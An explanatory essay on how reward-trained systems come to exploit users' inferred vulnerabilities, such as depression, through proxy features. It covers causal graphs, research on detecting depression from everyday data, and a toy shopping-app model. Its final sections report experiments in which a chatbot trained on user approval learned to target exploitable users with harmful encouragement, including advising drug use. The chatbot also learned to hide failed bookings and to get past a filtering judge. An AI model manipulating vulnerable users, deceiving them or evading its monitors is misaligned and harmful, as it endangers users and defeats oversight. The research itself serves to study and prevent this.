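# Preventing reward-optimizing systems from exploiting users' inferred vulnerabilities through proxies

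## Hidden vulnerabilities, proxies and the causal language used to describe them

Online shops, games and social media platforms use software to choose what each person sees. Companies commonly train this software to maximize a measured reward, such as clicks, purchases, time on the site or approving ratings. A system trained this way is an optimizer, and its choices can come to depend on facts about users that nobody entered into it. Few apps record which users are depressed, for example, but depression changes when people sleep, what they look at and how they spend, and apps record all of that. If depressed users bring in more reward under some treatment, training will favor that treatment for anyone whose data resemble theirs. Researchers in machine learning, law and philosophy have proposed ways to prevent this, and many of their proposals use a small set of terms from the study of cause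 and effect.

For example, an app might decide each night whether to show a user a late-night spending offer. Showing the offer gives the app a reward of 3 if the user is in a depressive episode and −1 otherwise, because other users find it a nuisance. Showing nothing gives a reward of 0. One user in ten is in an episode, and the app has no record of which users are.

Over a thousand users, showing the offer to everyone earns 300 from the hundred who are depressed and loses 900 on the rest, so an optimizer with no information about individuals would not show it. With a list of the depressed users, it would show the offer only to them and earn 300. Inference falls between these two cases. If a user's data put the chance of an episode at *p*, the offer earns on average 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 25%. Suppose 60% of depressed users and 15% of the others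 are active after 2 a.m. Then 195 users are active at that hour, of whom 60, or 31%, are depressed. Showing the offer to all 195 earns 180 and loses 135. The app therefore makes 45 with a rule that uses only the time of night, even though more than two-thirds of the people it selects are not depressed.

Can anyone stop the app from profiting from a depression that nobody told it about?

The payoffs are invented, but there is some evidence linking illness, sleeplessness and spending. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, surveyed nearly 5,500 people with mental health problems for *Crisis spending, consumers and the shops that never close* (2016). Of these, 93% reported spending more when unwell, and four in ten reported spending more late at night at such times. That survey had no comparison group, but *Convenience at a Cost* (Holkar and Lees, 2020) provided one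 from a national poll of 2,000 people. Among those who shopped online, 29% of people with a mental health problem in the past two years had spent more than they could afford in the past year, compared with 12% of people who had never had one. Neither study measured how much retailers earned from the difference. Holkar and Lees also found that 59% of respondents in a separate survey, all with experience of mental health problems, considered online shopping useful when they were unwell, so a rule that kept shops away from depressed people would also deprive some of them of a useful service.

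### What counts as a vulnerability

*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes how a model that a company trains on behavioral data for an ordinary purpose, such as recommending products, may form a representation of a person's vulnerability and act on it without anyone intending this. The paper defines a person as vulnerable when lasting or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly difficult for them to choose autonomously and to act with full consideration of the consequences. Under this definition, someone with an anxiety disorder can be vulnerable, and so can someone who is anxious for a single evening.

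They tie each condition to a setting in which it matters: low impulse control to in-game purchases, the increased risk-taking of bipolar disorder to online gambling, and feeling sad or down to compensatory shopping, as in the case of the late-night offer. They locate the problem in the condition becoming entangled with whatever the system optimizes. Depressed users of a social network, for example, might engage more with sad and hopeless posts. A platform that maximizes engagement would then show them more such posts, which may deepen their depression. It would do so by the same procedure that harmlessly shows more taco recipes to someone who likes tacos.

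Depression is a latent variable here, something real that is not recorded directly and can only be inferred from other data. Clinicians also infer it, from interviews and questionnaires. Strümke and colleagues stress that no single behavior identifies a condition like low impulse control, so they propose questions for auditors to ask about a suspect model instead of a list of features to look for. They argue for their proposals but say they could not test them because suitable data sets do not exist.

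Several other writers object to treating vulnerability as a fixed property of certain people. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that someone may become vulnerable after a divorce or a lost job, and that a person who is hard to mislead can still be easily drawn into an unhealthy attachment. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo adopt the bioethicist Florencia Luna's description of vulnerability as "a layer and not a label". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, classifies vulnerability by degree. It places a user who has managed type 1 diabetes for fifteen years at the lowest level, "none", so a diagnosis alone does not make someone vulnerable in the relevant sense.

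A vulnerability is a lasting or temporary condition that makes it harder for a person to choose in their own interest. People with temporary vulnerabilities are harder to protect, because a register of vulnerable customers drawn up when they open their accounts goes out of date, while the app's behavioral data are updated every night and reflect the condition as it comes and goes.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

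Offers and depression can be correlated for several different reasons, and causal graphs help distinguish them. A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob affects the gas level, the gas level affects the flame, and the flame affects how well the meat cooks, so the cooked meat is a descendant of the knob. The arrows represent equations that give each variable's value from the values of its direct causes.

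In the graph for the late-night offer, an arrow runs from depression to night-time activity, because depressed people sleep badly, and another runs from night-time activity to the app's decision, because the app reads the record of that activity. The decision and depression each have an arrow to the reward, because showing the offer earns 3 if the user is depressed and loses 1 otherwise. If *O* is 1 when the app shows the offer and *D* is 1 when the user is depressed, and both are otherwise 0, the reward is *R* = *O*(4*D* − 1).

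Three additions complete the graph. Night shifts also cause night-time activity, with no depression involved. Job loss is a shared cause of depression and the location record, because it can bring on depression and also ends the morning commute, which the app can detect in location data and use in its decision. Finally, an arrow runs from tonight's offer to next month's depression, through debt and regret. "Impulse buys cause guilt which builds up to depression," one participant told Holkar and Lees. Tonight's depression and next month's must be separate variables because this kind of graph cannot contain loops.

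A causal graph lets us distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. Observing night-time activity provides evidence about its causes. Among users active after 2 a.m., 31% are depressed, compared with 10% of all users. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding its usual causes, which *Causal Models* describes as breaking the arrows that point into the variable. For example, pouring kerosene on the grill and lighting it changes the flame and the meat, but not the knob or the gas level.

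Suppose the app picks users at random and keeps them up past 2 a.m. with a live event. Only 10% of these users are depressed, the same as in the whole population, because they are awake due to the event and not their health. (This assumes that one short night does not bring on a depressive episode.) An offer to them loses 0.6 on average. If *N* = 1 means that a user is active at night, the probability of depression given *N* = 1 is 31%, while the probability given do(*N* = 1), where "do" marks an intervention, is 10%.

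A counterfactual describes what would have happened to one particular user, on one particular night, if one fact had been different. To work this out, one first infers from the evidence what must have been true of the user, then changes that one fact and recomputes everything it affects. For example, two depressed users who are awake at 2 a.m. and looking at the same offer may have identical records in the app. One is awake because of the depression, and without it would have been asleep and received no offer. The other works nights and would have received the same offer even in perfect health.

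Supposing that a user is not depressed does not change the causes of the depression, such as losing a job, so the commuting data stay the same. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, formally defines these levels as seeing, doing and imagining, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who first distinguished them.

Causal language is necessary because statistics about a decision can fail to show how it came about. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves a result of this kind for decisions that should not depend on a protected attribute such as gender. Two different causal graphs can produce exactly the same joint statistics even though the attribute has an objectionable influence on the decision in only one of them. No test that uses only those statistics can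 tell the graphs apart, so distinguishing them requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what.

### Use, influence and shared causes

An app's decisions can be bound up with depression in three ways that are easy to run together.

A system uses a vulnerability when it chooses an action because the user is, or probably is, vulnerable. In the simplest causal path in the example, depression leads to night-time activity, which triggers the offer. If a treatment lifted the depression and the user began to sleep at night, the offers would stop.

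Influence on a vulnerability means gaining reward by creating, prolonging or worsening the condition. The decision affects the user's later state, which in turn affects later reward. Suppose an episode lasts ten nights and the app can show one offer each night, so that an episode is worth 30 in reward. Showing an offer to a healthy user loses 1 in reward tonight, but if the offer has more than a one-in-thirty chance of setting off an episode, an optimizer that counts future reward gains more than it loses on average by showing it. This can happen without inference about anyone, since an app that treated every user identically could still gain reward by making some of them ill.

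The ethical literature also distinguishes between exploiting vulnerability and creating it. DiPaola and Calo hold that it is wrong both to take advantage of vulnerable people and to make people vulnerable for that purpose. A companion chatbot would do both, in their example, if it encouraged flirtation and then sold erotic chat as a premium service late at night. Xu and colleagues call vulnerability "pathogenic" when the response to a problem creates or worsens it, as when a system built to comfort lonely people deepens their dependence on it. Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, in *Vulnerable by Design*, argue that regulators focus too much on users' characteristics and too little on recommender systems whose design makes people vulnerable. A safeguard that only stops systems from exploiting existing vulnerabilities would not address that criticism.

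Shared causes are the most confusing of the three. If the app ignores night-time activity and shows the offer to people who have stopped commuting, the offer will go disproportionately to depressed users, because job loss causes both the depression and the end of the commute. Yet no arrow leads from depression to the decision. As Kilbertus and colleagues note, an attribute and a decision may be statistically dependent even when no directed path leads from one to the other.

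Whether such a case is innocent depends on where the reward comes from. If the app were deciding whether to show a budgeting tool that was worth more to anyone out of work, depressed or not, its decision would correlate with depression without using it. The spending offer is different because its reward depends on the depression itself. If the user were cured overnight, the location record would stay the same, so the app would still show the offer, but it would now lose 1 in reward. Training gave weight to the missing commute only because it signals probable depression. The app is acting on that probability, so it is using the vulnerability even though the depression did not cause the data.

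An app's behavior can also depend on a user's depression without exploiting it. An app that showed a helpline number to users who seemed depressed would depend on their condition through the same causal arrows as the spending offer, so a blanket ban on dependence would rule out both. Facebook had offered suicide-prevention tools for more than ten years when Strümke and colleagues wrote. They say such tools may help vulnerable people but doubt that users really volunteer their data for that purpose.

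Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, needed a definition of exploitation to label replies from customer-service chatbots whose operators had given them a sales goal. They count a reply as exploitative if at least one sentence uses the situation a customer has disclosed as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's preferred option, decide at once or stop asking other people. Sympathizing and explaining costs do not count. In their opening example, a customer who says that money is extremely tight must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The chatbot, instructed to promote the voucher, cites the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it, whereas citing them in favor of the refund would have been good advice.

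Their rule works because a written reply contains its reasons. An app that shows or withholds an offer without explanation gives none, so anyone judging its conduct has to examine the causal routes and what earns the reward. A forbidden pathway is a route by which the vulnerability may not affect the decision, or by which the decision may not earn reward. The graph lets people specify these routes precisely, but people have to decide which ones to forbid.

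### What makes a feature a proxy

In the broad sense, a proxy is a recorded feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about the vulnerability. Night-time activity and the missing commute are both proxies for depression in this sense. Combinations matter because a feature can be uninformative alone. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language a family speaks at home, which reveals much more about whether they are immigrants when combined with the country they live in. Similarly, activity at 2 a.m. is weak evidence of depression in a night-shift worker but better evidence in someone who used to leave for the office at seven.

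Tschantz surveyed how researchers and lawyers use the word "proxy" and found no agreement. He distinguishes a feature's capacity to stand in for a hidden attribute from a model's actual use of the feature. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, adopt the same distinction for European discrimination law. They observe that a photograph of a face can reveal skin color, but a system trained on such photographs does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

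There are at least three positions on capacity. Some writers count any correlate of the attribute as a proxy. Tschantz considers this too broad and gives the counterexample of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race.

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that descends causally from the attribute and that people choose to label as a proxy. This definition usefully makes explicit that the label is a judgment, but it leaves out cases that most people would include. Tschantz mentions an employer that prefers applicants willing to gather shopping carts because it wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, but the low costs do not cause the willingness.

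The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz ask instead why a feature predicts an outcome. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the view with an insurer who notes that someone belongs to a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership is a proxy here because it predicts medical costs only through the mutation that causes the disease. If education shaped both vocabulary and religious belief, a hiring system that scored applicants' vocabulary would still not be using a proxy for religion, because vocabulary predicts job performance through education. Under a rough test from Tschantz, a proxy should stop predicting the outcome once one accounts for the hidden attribute.

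The app's two features come out differently under these definitions, and the same feature can change status with the decision it feeds.

| Feature and decision | Correlates with depression | Descendant of depression | Predicts reward only through depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time activity, for the spending offer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing commute, for the spending offer | Yes | No | Yes |
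| Missing commute, for the budgeting tool | Yes | No | No |

The middle row is the difficult case for prevention, because a safeguard that checked only the descendants of depression would pass the missing commute, and the optimizer would keep using it to earn reward from depressed users. Training on reward picks up any feature that predicts reward, whichever way the causal arrows point. In this example, a feature can predict the reward from an offer only through depression, because depression is the only user characteristic in the equation *R* = *O*(4*D* − 1). With real payoffs, a feature's predictive power would usually come partly from depression and partly from other things.

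That is a reason to keep the broad definition when looking for ways information about a vulnerability can reach a decision. But under that definition a great deal of behavioral data qualifies, most of it weakly, so calling a feature a proxy is not yet an objection to it. Tschantz does not endorse any single definition. He argues that research that sets out to eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either adopt an artificially narrow meaning of the term or disallow almost all classification. A usable rule for the late-night offer would have to specify which effect of the depression it forbids, and forbid that effect through every feature that could transmit it.

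## What everyday data reveals about depression

In the example, depressed users are four times as likely as others to be active after 2 a.m., but few real signals are that strong. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to infer depression from what people write, where they take their phones and when they use them. Their results range from barely better than chance to about as good as a screening questionnaire.

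Most studies that use everyday data to predict depression measure it with the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ, which asks how often in the past two weeks someone has had symptoms such as low mood, tiredness or trouble sleeping. A score of 10 or more on the eight- or nine-question version conventionally marks moderate depression or worse, though it is not a diagnosis. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

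### Posts, phones and conversations

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018), an early study, identified depression from medical records instead of a questionnaire. It covered 683 emergency-department patients, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. A model using only the Facebook posts these patients had written before the diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.69, or 0.72 with posts from the last six months alone. That roughly matched the accuracy of screening surveys. Words expressing sadness, loneliness and hostility helped predict a diagnosis, as did more frequent use of "I" and "me". Posting times, the study's closest equivalent to the app's night-time record, gave an AUC of only 0.54.

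Phone sensing goes back to StudentLife, a project that linked college students' phone data to their depression, stress and grades, according to *PULSE* (2026), a paper on support for cancer survivors. *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (Terhorst, Messner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two weeks of phone data from each of 107 mostly young adults. Longer screen time correlated with higher PHQ scores (0.37). The phone features together accounted for about 20% of the variation in severity, while participants' own ratings of their mood, stress and sleep accounted for 35%. A pooled analysis cited in that paper found that people with more severe symptoms travel shorter distances (a correlation of −0.25) and spend slightly more time at home (0.10). A systematic review, *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*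 (2025), also identifies sleep duration, wake-up time, call logs and step counts as promising features.

The newest studies use conversations with chatbots. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 766 people donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in the PHQ. Those who scored 10 or more held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. They also talked more about loneliness and trouble with other people, and used more first-person pronouns. A simple model based on counts of word categories reached an AUC of only 0.59.

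Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, did far better, with an AUC of 0.88. They trained a large language model on users' first week of conversation with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs them all, and tested it on 422 other users. Part of the improvement probably comes from the stronger model. But people open Ash to talk about their mood and sleep, whereas most ChatGPT histories consist of emails, code and factual questions. The two results therefore do not show how well a strong model would do with ordinary chats.

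Users reveal a great deal in conversations about mental health, even when they do not set out to describe an illness. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 such conversations from survey profiles and tried to recover the profiles from the text. Of these conversations, 239 exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute. The conversations were synthetic, but real counseling transcripts showed a similar overall amount of disclosure.

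Inferring changes in depression no longer requires labeled examples. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave phone and wearable data to a general-purpose language model that had not been trained for the task. Separate copies of the model examined sleep, activity, movement and phone use, and others combined their findings. The system judged whether each person's depression score had improved, stayed the same or worsened since an earlier questionnaire. On the larger of two data sets, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing "the same" and 47% for the best conventionally trained model. The system needed each person's earlier score, which a shopping app would not have.

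### Where the predictions fail

High accuracies often come from small groups of similar people. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.82 for predicting depression from location data among 57 students. Students who were more depressed changed location less and divided their time less evenly among places. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 5,262 users of a mood-tracking app across the United States, the AUC fell to 0.57. Location revealed less about depression in this more varied population, even though the researchers had trained a new model on it. Separate models for narrower groups, such as people of one age range or one type of area, had an average AUC of 0.52.

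Models lose more accuracy when they are applied to new people. GLOBEM, a benchmark described in *PULSE*, tested 18 algorithms on four data sets, and many of the depression results were near chance when the training and test data came from different sets. According to research summarized in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025), accuracy can suffer even when a model is used at the same institution a year later. Few studies could detect these losses. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026), a review, reports that the median phone-sensing study has about 60 participants and that only 2% of studies include external validation. This is a reason for caution about the 89% average accuracy that Terhorst and colleagues quote from a pooled analysis of wearable devices.

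Signals of depression also differ between groups. According to Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site, Rai and colleagues found that a model based on Facebook language was less than a third as predictive of depression for Black users as for white users, and still performed poorly after training on Black users' posts. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that people may hide such feelings on Facebook because it is public, particularly if they expect prejudice. If De Freitas is right, private chats could reveal signs of depression that people keep out of public posts.

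Another difficulty is that the labels may be proxies, because researchers who cannot get diagnoses often use online behavior instead. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested this practice for schizophrenia. They trained one model on people who followed a schizophrenia charity on Twitter, another on people who announced a diagnosis there, and a third on people whose announcements psychiatrists judged genuine. In tests on people labeled the same way, the AUCs were 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85. On 20 clinically diagnosed patients and 9 healthy volunteers, they fell to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.51.

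The charity's followers included many people who discuss mental health without being ill, so the model trained on them had learned to rely on phrases like "mental health". A model trained on actual patients scored 0.82. The test group was tiny, and nearly all its posts came from Facebook while the substitute labels came from Twitter, which may explain some of the drop. Still, a model can predict the labels it was trained on very well while capturing little about the illness.

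When few users are depressed, even an accurate model can flag mostly people who are not. Tieleman and colleagues' system flagged 92% of users who scored 10 or more and 36% of those who scored lower. Because about four in five Ash users in the study scored 10 or more, 91% of its flags were correct. Among a thousand users of the shopping app, about 100 of whom would be depressed, the same error rates would produce 92 correct flags and 324 false ones, so only 22% of the flagged users would be depressed. The ChatGPT model is weaker. About a quarter of Sehgal and colleagues' participants scored 10 or more, compared with 34% of those the model flagged. Its flag therefore multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.5, which would raise a 10% chance to 14%.

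### The inputs set the ceiling

A better model can make more of the same data, but only up to a limit. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. Let *D* be a user's depression, *X* everything the app has recorded about the user, and *Z* anything a model computes from *X*. Then

*I*(*D*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *X*),

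where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The limit covers a model's final prediction and also any estimate of the user's state that a language model forms internally.

Suppose the app records only whether each of 1,000 users was active after 2 a.m. Among the 195 who were, 31% are depressed, compared with 5% of the other 805. No model, however large, can tell from this record alone which of the 195 are depressed. The uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen user is depressed is 0.47 bits, and the night-time record removes only about 0.07 bits. Strümke and colleagues would therefore have an auditor first ask whether the training data contain enough information to infer a vulnerability.

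However, a model's poor accuracy does not prove that the data reveal little about depression. Ji and colleagues tested several methods from earlier research, using the same language model and sensor records as for their own method. On the larger data set, the earlier methods were 29% to 34% accurate and their own was 56% accurate, so the records contained information that the earlier methods missed. Müller and colleagues' weak national result is better evidence that the data are limited, because three different algorithms all performed poorly with the location features, but a better set of features might still improve the result.

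The limit on what the app can infer about depression also rises with each message, purchase and ignored offer it records, so a limit estimated from tonight's data may be too low by next month.

### Adding weak signals together

Combining signals is easiest to follow in odds. A 10% chance of depression is odds of 1 to 9. If a signal is twice as common among depressed people as among others, seeing it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. A second signal of the same strength doubles them again to 4 to 9, or 31%, the same as the night-time record in the example. After five such signals, the odds are 32 to 9, or 78%.

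This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among depressed people and also among people who are not depressed. Within each group, people who show one signal must be no more likely than the rest to show another. Behavioral signals often don't meet this condition. Someone who sleeps badly will have more night-time activity, more screen time and a later wake-up time, and an app that treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would count the same bad night three times.

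Suppose each signal alone doubles the odds, but each one after the first multiplies them by only 1.2 because most of what it shows is already known.

| Signals observed | Chance of depression if independent | Chance of depression if overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 21% |
| 3 | 47% | 24% |
| 4 | 64% | 28% |
| 5 | 78% | 32% |

If the later signals only repeated the first, the chance would stay at 18% however many the app collected.

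In real data sets, different sources of information about depression overlap considerably. *Head versus heart* (2022), a study of loneliness and depression, found that predictions of depression correlated with the true scores at 0.253 when based on age and gender, 0.312 when based on Facebook language, and only 0.321 when based on both. Two uncorrelated sources of those strengths would have given about 0.40 together, so the information in the language was largely the same as that in age and gender. Eichstaedt and colleagues likewise gained almost nothing by adding posting times and post lengths to the words. Terhorst and colleagues found less overlap, with phone features and participants' own ratings accounting for 20% and 35% of the variation separately, and 45% together.

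Few people show every signal, even when the signals are independent. If each of the five appears in 40% of depressed users and 20% of others, the app could be 78% sure that a user with all five is depressed, but only about one user in a thousand has all five. About 84 in a thousand have three or more, and 32 of those 84, or 38%, are depressed. This figure is lower partly because the absence of a signal is evidence against depression.

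### Why a rough guess is enough

A group in which 38% of people are depressed would be a poor basis for a diagnosis. Sehgal and colleagues consider their model too weak for screening, because a clinic that acted on its flags would miss half the people it was looking for and alarm many who were well. An optimizer can profit without meeting that standard. If the app showed the offer to those 84 users, it would earn about 95 from the depressed ones and lose 1 on each of the other 52. It would gain 43, almost as much as it made from the night-time rule, even though most of its guesses would be wrong.

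The guess has to be good enough to change the decision. The two flags from the chatbot studies give probabilities of 14% and 22% for this population, both below the 25% at which the offer becomes worth making. One more independent signal that doubled the odds would raise the first to just over 25% and the second to 36%.

Bad labels are also less of an obstacle for the app than for researchers. It can learn from which users bring in reward, without needing anyone's diagnosis, and it can keep learning from its own customers instead of relying on a model trained on students. But if its only data were location records as uninformative as those in Müller and colleagues' national sample, it would find few users worth targeting, however long it trained.

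## How reward training finds vulnerable users and acts on them

An app with more informative records can come to target depressed users without anyone planning it. The late-night offer increases the expected reward once the chance of depression passes 25%, so it takes two independent signals, each doubling the odds of depression, to trigger it. Operators sometimes give an assistant a hidden sales goal, as in the chatbots that Jiang and colleagues studied, but here the reward alone is enough to produce the targeting.

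### Learning the threshold from reward

Suppose the app records two independent signals, each found in 40% of depressed users and 20% of others. During a trial, it shows the offer to all 1,000 users and adds up the revenue from each group.

| Signals recorded | Users | Depressed users | Total reward from the offer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 612 | 36 | −468 | −0.76 |
| One | 336 | 48 | −144 | −0.43 |
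| Both | 52 | 16 | +12 | +0.23 |

The app can target the offer without access to the number of depressed users in each group. The offer yields a net gain only among the 52 users with both signals, so after the trial the app would show it only to them.

Most systems learn gradually and from far more than two signals, with the same result. Let *x* stand for everything the app has recorded about a user, *P*(*x*) for the share of users who have that record, *p*(*x*) for the chance that such a user is depressed, and π(*x*) for the probability that the app shows them the offer. The average reward per user is

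*J* = Σ *P*(*x*) π(*x*) [4*p*(*x*) − 1],

where the sum runs over all possible records and the brackets hold the offer's average reward for each. Raising π(*x*) slightly changes *J* at the rate *P*(*x*)[4*p*(*x*) − 1]. Training that follows this slope therefore makes the offer more likely for records where depression is more than 25% probable, and less likely for all others.

The app receives the quantity in brackets only as an average of past rewards, but how common depression is in each group can be calculated from that average. For the last row, adding 1 to 0.23 and dividing by 4 gives 31%. An engineer who searched the system for a variable called "depression" would find only a prediction of reward, which carries the same information.

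The app is selective because the offer loses reward with most people. If an offer gains *g* in reward from a depressed user and loses *c* with anyone else, showing it raises expected reward when the chance of depression is above *c*/(*g* + *c*). If the app lost only 0.1 by annoying a healthy user, this threshold would fall to 3%, and even users with neither signal would see the offer. If it lost 3, the threshold would be 50%, and the app would need much better evidence before showing the offer.

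The system also has to show the offer at least occasionally to users with both signals, or it will have no rewards from that group to learn from. One might expect safety training to protect a chatbot in this way, by making harmful replies so rare that they never earn approval.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A second language model played the users it talked to and rated each of its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up feedback and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model toward the approved replies and away from the disapproved ones, then repeated the cycle with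 new conversations. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, whereas many other methods need people to compare two replies to the same message.

They built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening prompts between them.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
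|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble, overspend or take drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | Hearing nothing about a booking that had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful | Play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
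| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first every simulated user gave feedback of this kind. Before training, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some action-advice ones. Harmful replies emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Random variation in the model's replies was enough for training to find the ones that earned more approval.

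In the therapy-talk setting, the user already wants to do something harmful, and the model is rewarded for exploiting this vulnerability by supporting the harmful behavior. In the action-advice setting, the user is undecided, and the model influences them toward the harmful choice because that leads to higher ratings later in the conversation.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward encouragement, so they split that setting's users into two groups. The profiles of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged them. The other users had profiles describing them as independent and gave feedback that favored sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while behaving appropriately with everyone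 else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable group shrank.

In one comparison, a model trained with 10% exploitable users answered the same message under two different user profiles. The message was from a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was exhausted at work. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. When his profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model praised his three days off the drug and questioned his belief that he needed it.

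Disapproval from ordinary users has the same effect as the loss of 1 in the shopping app. A model that encouraged everyone would lose approval from 98% of users, so the highest reward goes to a model that can tell vulnerable users from ordinary ones.

### How the model recognized exploitable users

A profile that describes someone as gullible is an unusually direct clue. Williams and colleagues ran four more versions of the therapy setting to test whether the model depended on it. In each version, half of the users were exploitable.

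Two of these versions had no profiles, so the model had only what users wrote. In the easier one, exploitable users wrote noticeably different messages from other users. For example, an exploitable smoker wondered whether a few cigarettes would really be so terrible, while a smoker who wasn't exploitable was ashamed and wanted to quit before a baby arrived. The model learned to target exploitable users faster than it had with profiles. In the harder version, both kinds of users made excuses for themselves. The model struggled to tell which kind a user was from a single message but had no trouble when the conversation lasted two turns.

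Another version gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Because the groups were equal in size, 79% of the harmful conversations were with users who would reward the harmful behavior. If only 2% of users were exploitable and the rates stayed the same, that share would be 7%. Williams and colleagues expect that the rates would change with the mix of users, because when the model cannot tell the groups apart, the expected reward from a harmful reply depends on how common exploitable users are.

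A shopping app could also learn from users' responses by treating the first offer as a test. Suppose an episode has ten nights left and a user's response to one offer reveals whether they are depressed. The app could make the offer to everyone once, then keep making it only to those who turn out to be depressed. It would earn 30 from each depressed user and lose 1 on each other user, an average gain of 2.1 per user, without any earlier data. The 25% threshold holds only for an app that maximizes only tonight's reward.

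The last version restored the profiles, but they differed between the groups only in the user's favorite color. Exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, which the profiles indicated through details such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the profiles described exploitable users as gullible.

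Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have prompted the model to take extra care, so that it produced fewer harmful replies for training to reward. A favorite color gives the model no reason to take such care. Liking red has nothing to do with being easy to exploit, but it predicted approval in the training data, so the model could learn to single out users who liked it. A reviewer who searched the profiles for anything related to mental health or suggestibility would have found nothing to remove.

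This experiment does not show how well a weaker proxy would work. Color separated the two groups completely, whereas night-time activity in the shopping example is also common among healthy users. Williams and colleagues also did not test the color clue with the 2% population. The final amount of harm is hard to compare across versions, because in milder areas such as overspending, the judge model counted encouragement as harmful only if its input also described the user as gullible. They estimate that this limited the measured rate to about 85% in the versions without that description.

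### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior by adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, taken from two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. One likely reason is that they did not contradict what the model had learned. A model can refuse dangerous requests in general and still encourage a particular kind of user if the safety examples don't include such users.

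The researchers also tried having a different model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before each round of training and remove those it considered harmful. They varied its instructions, had it score harm on a five-point scale, and in one version used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. This filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every case.

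Filtering failed for two reasons. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. In booking assistance, the judge missed the problem. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge's instructions had specifically said that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

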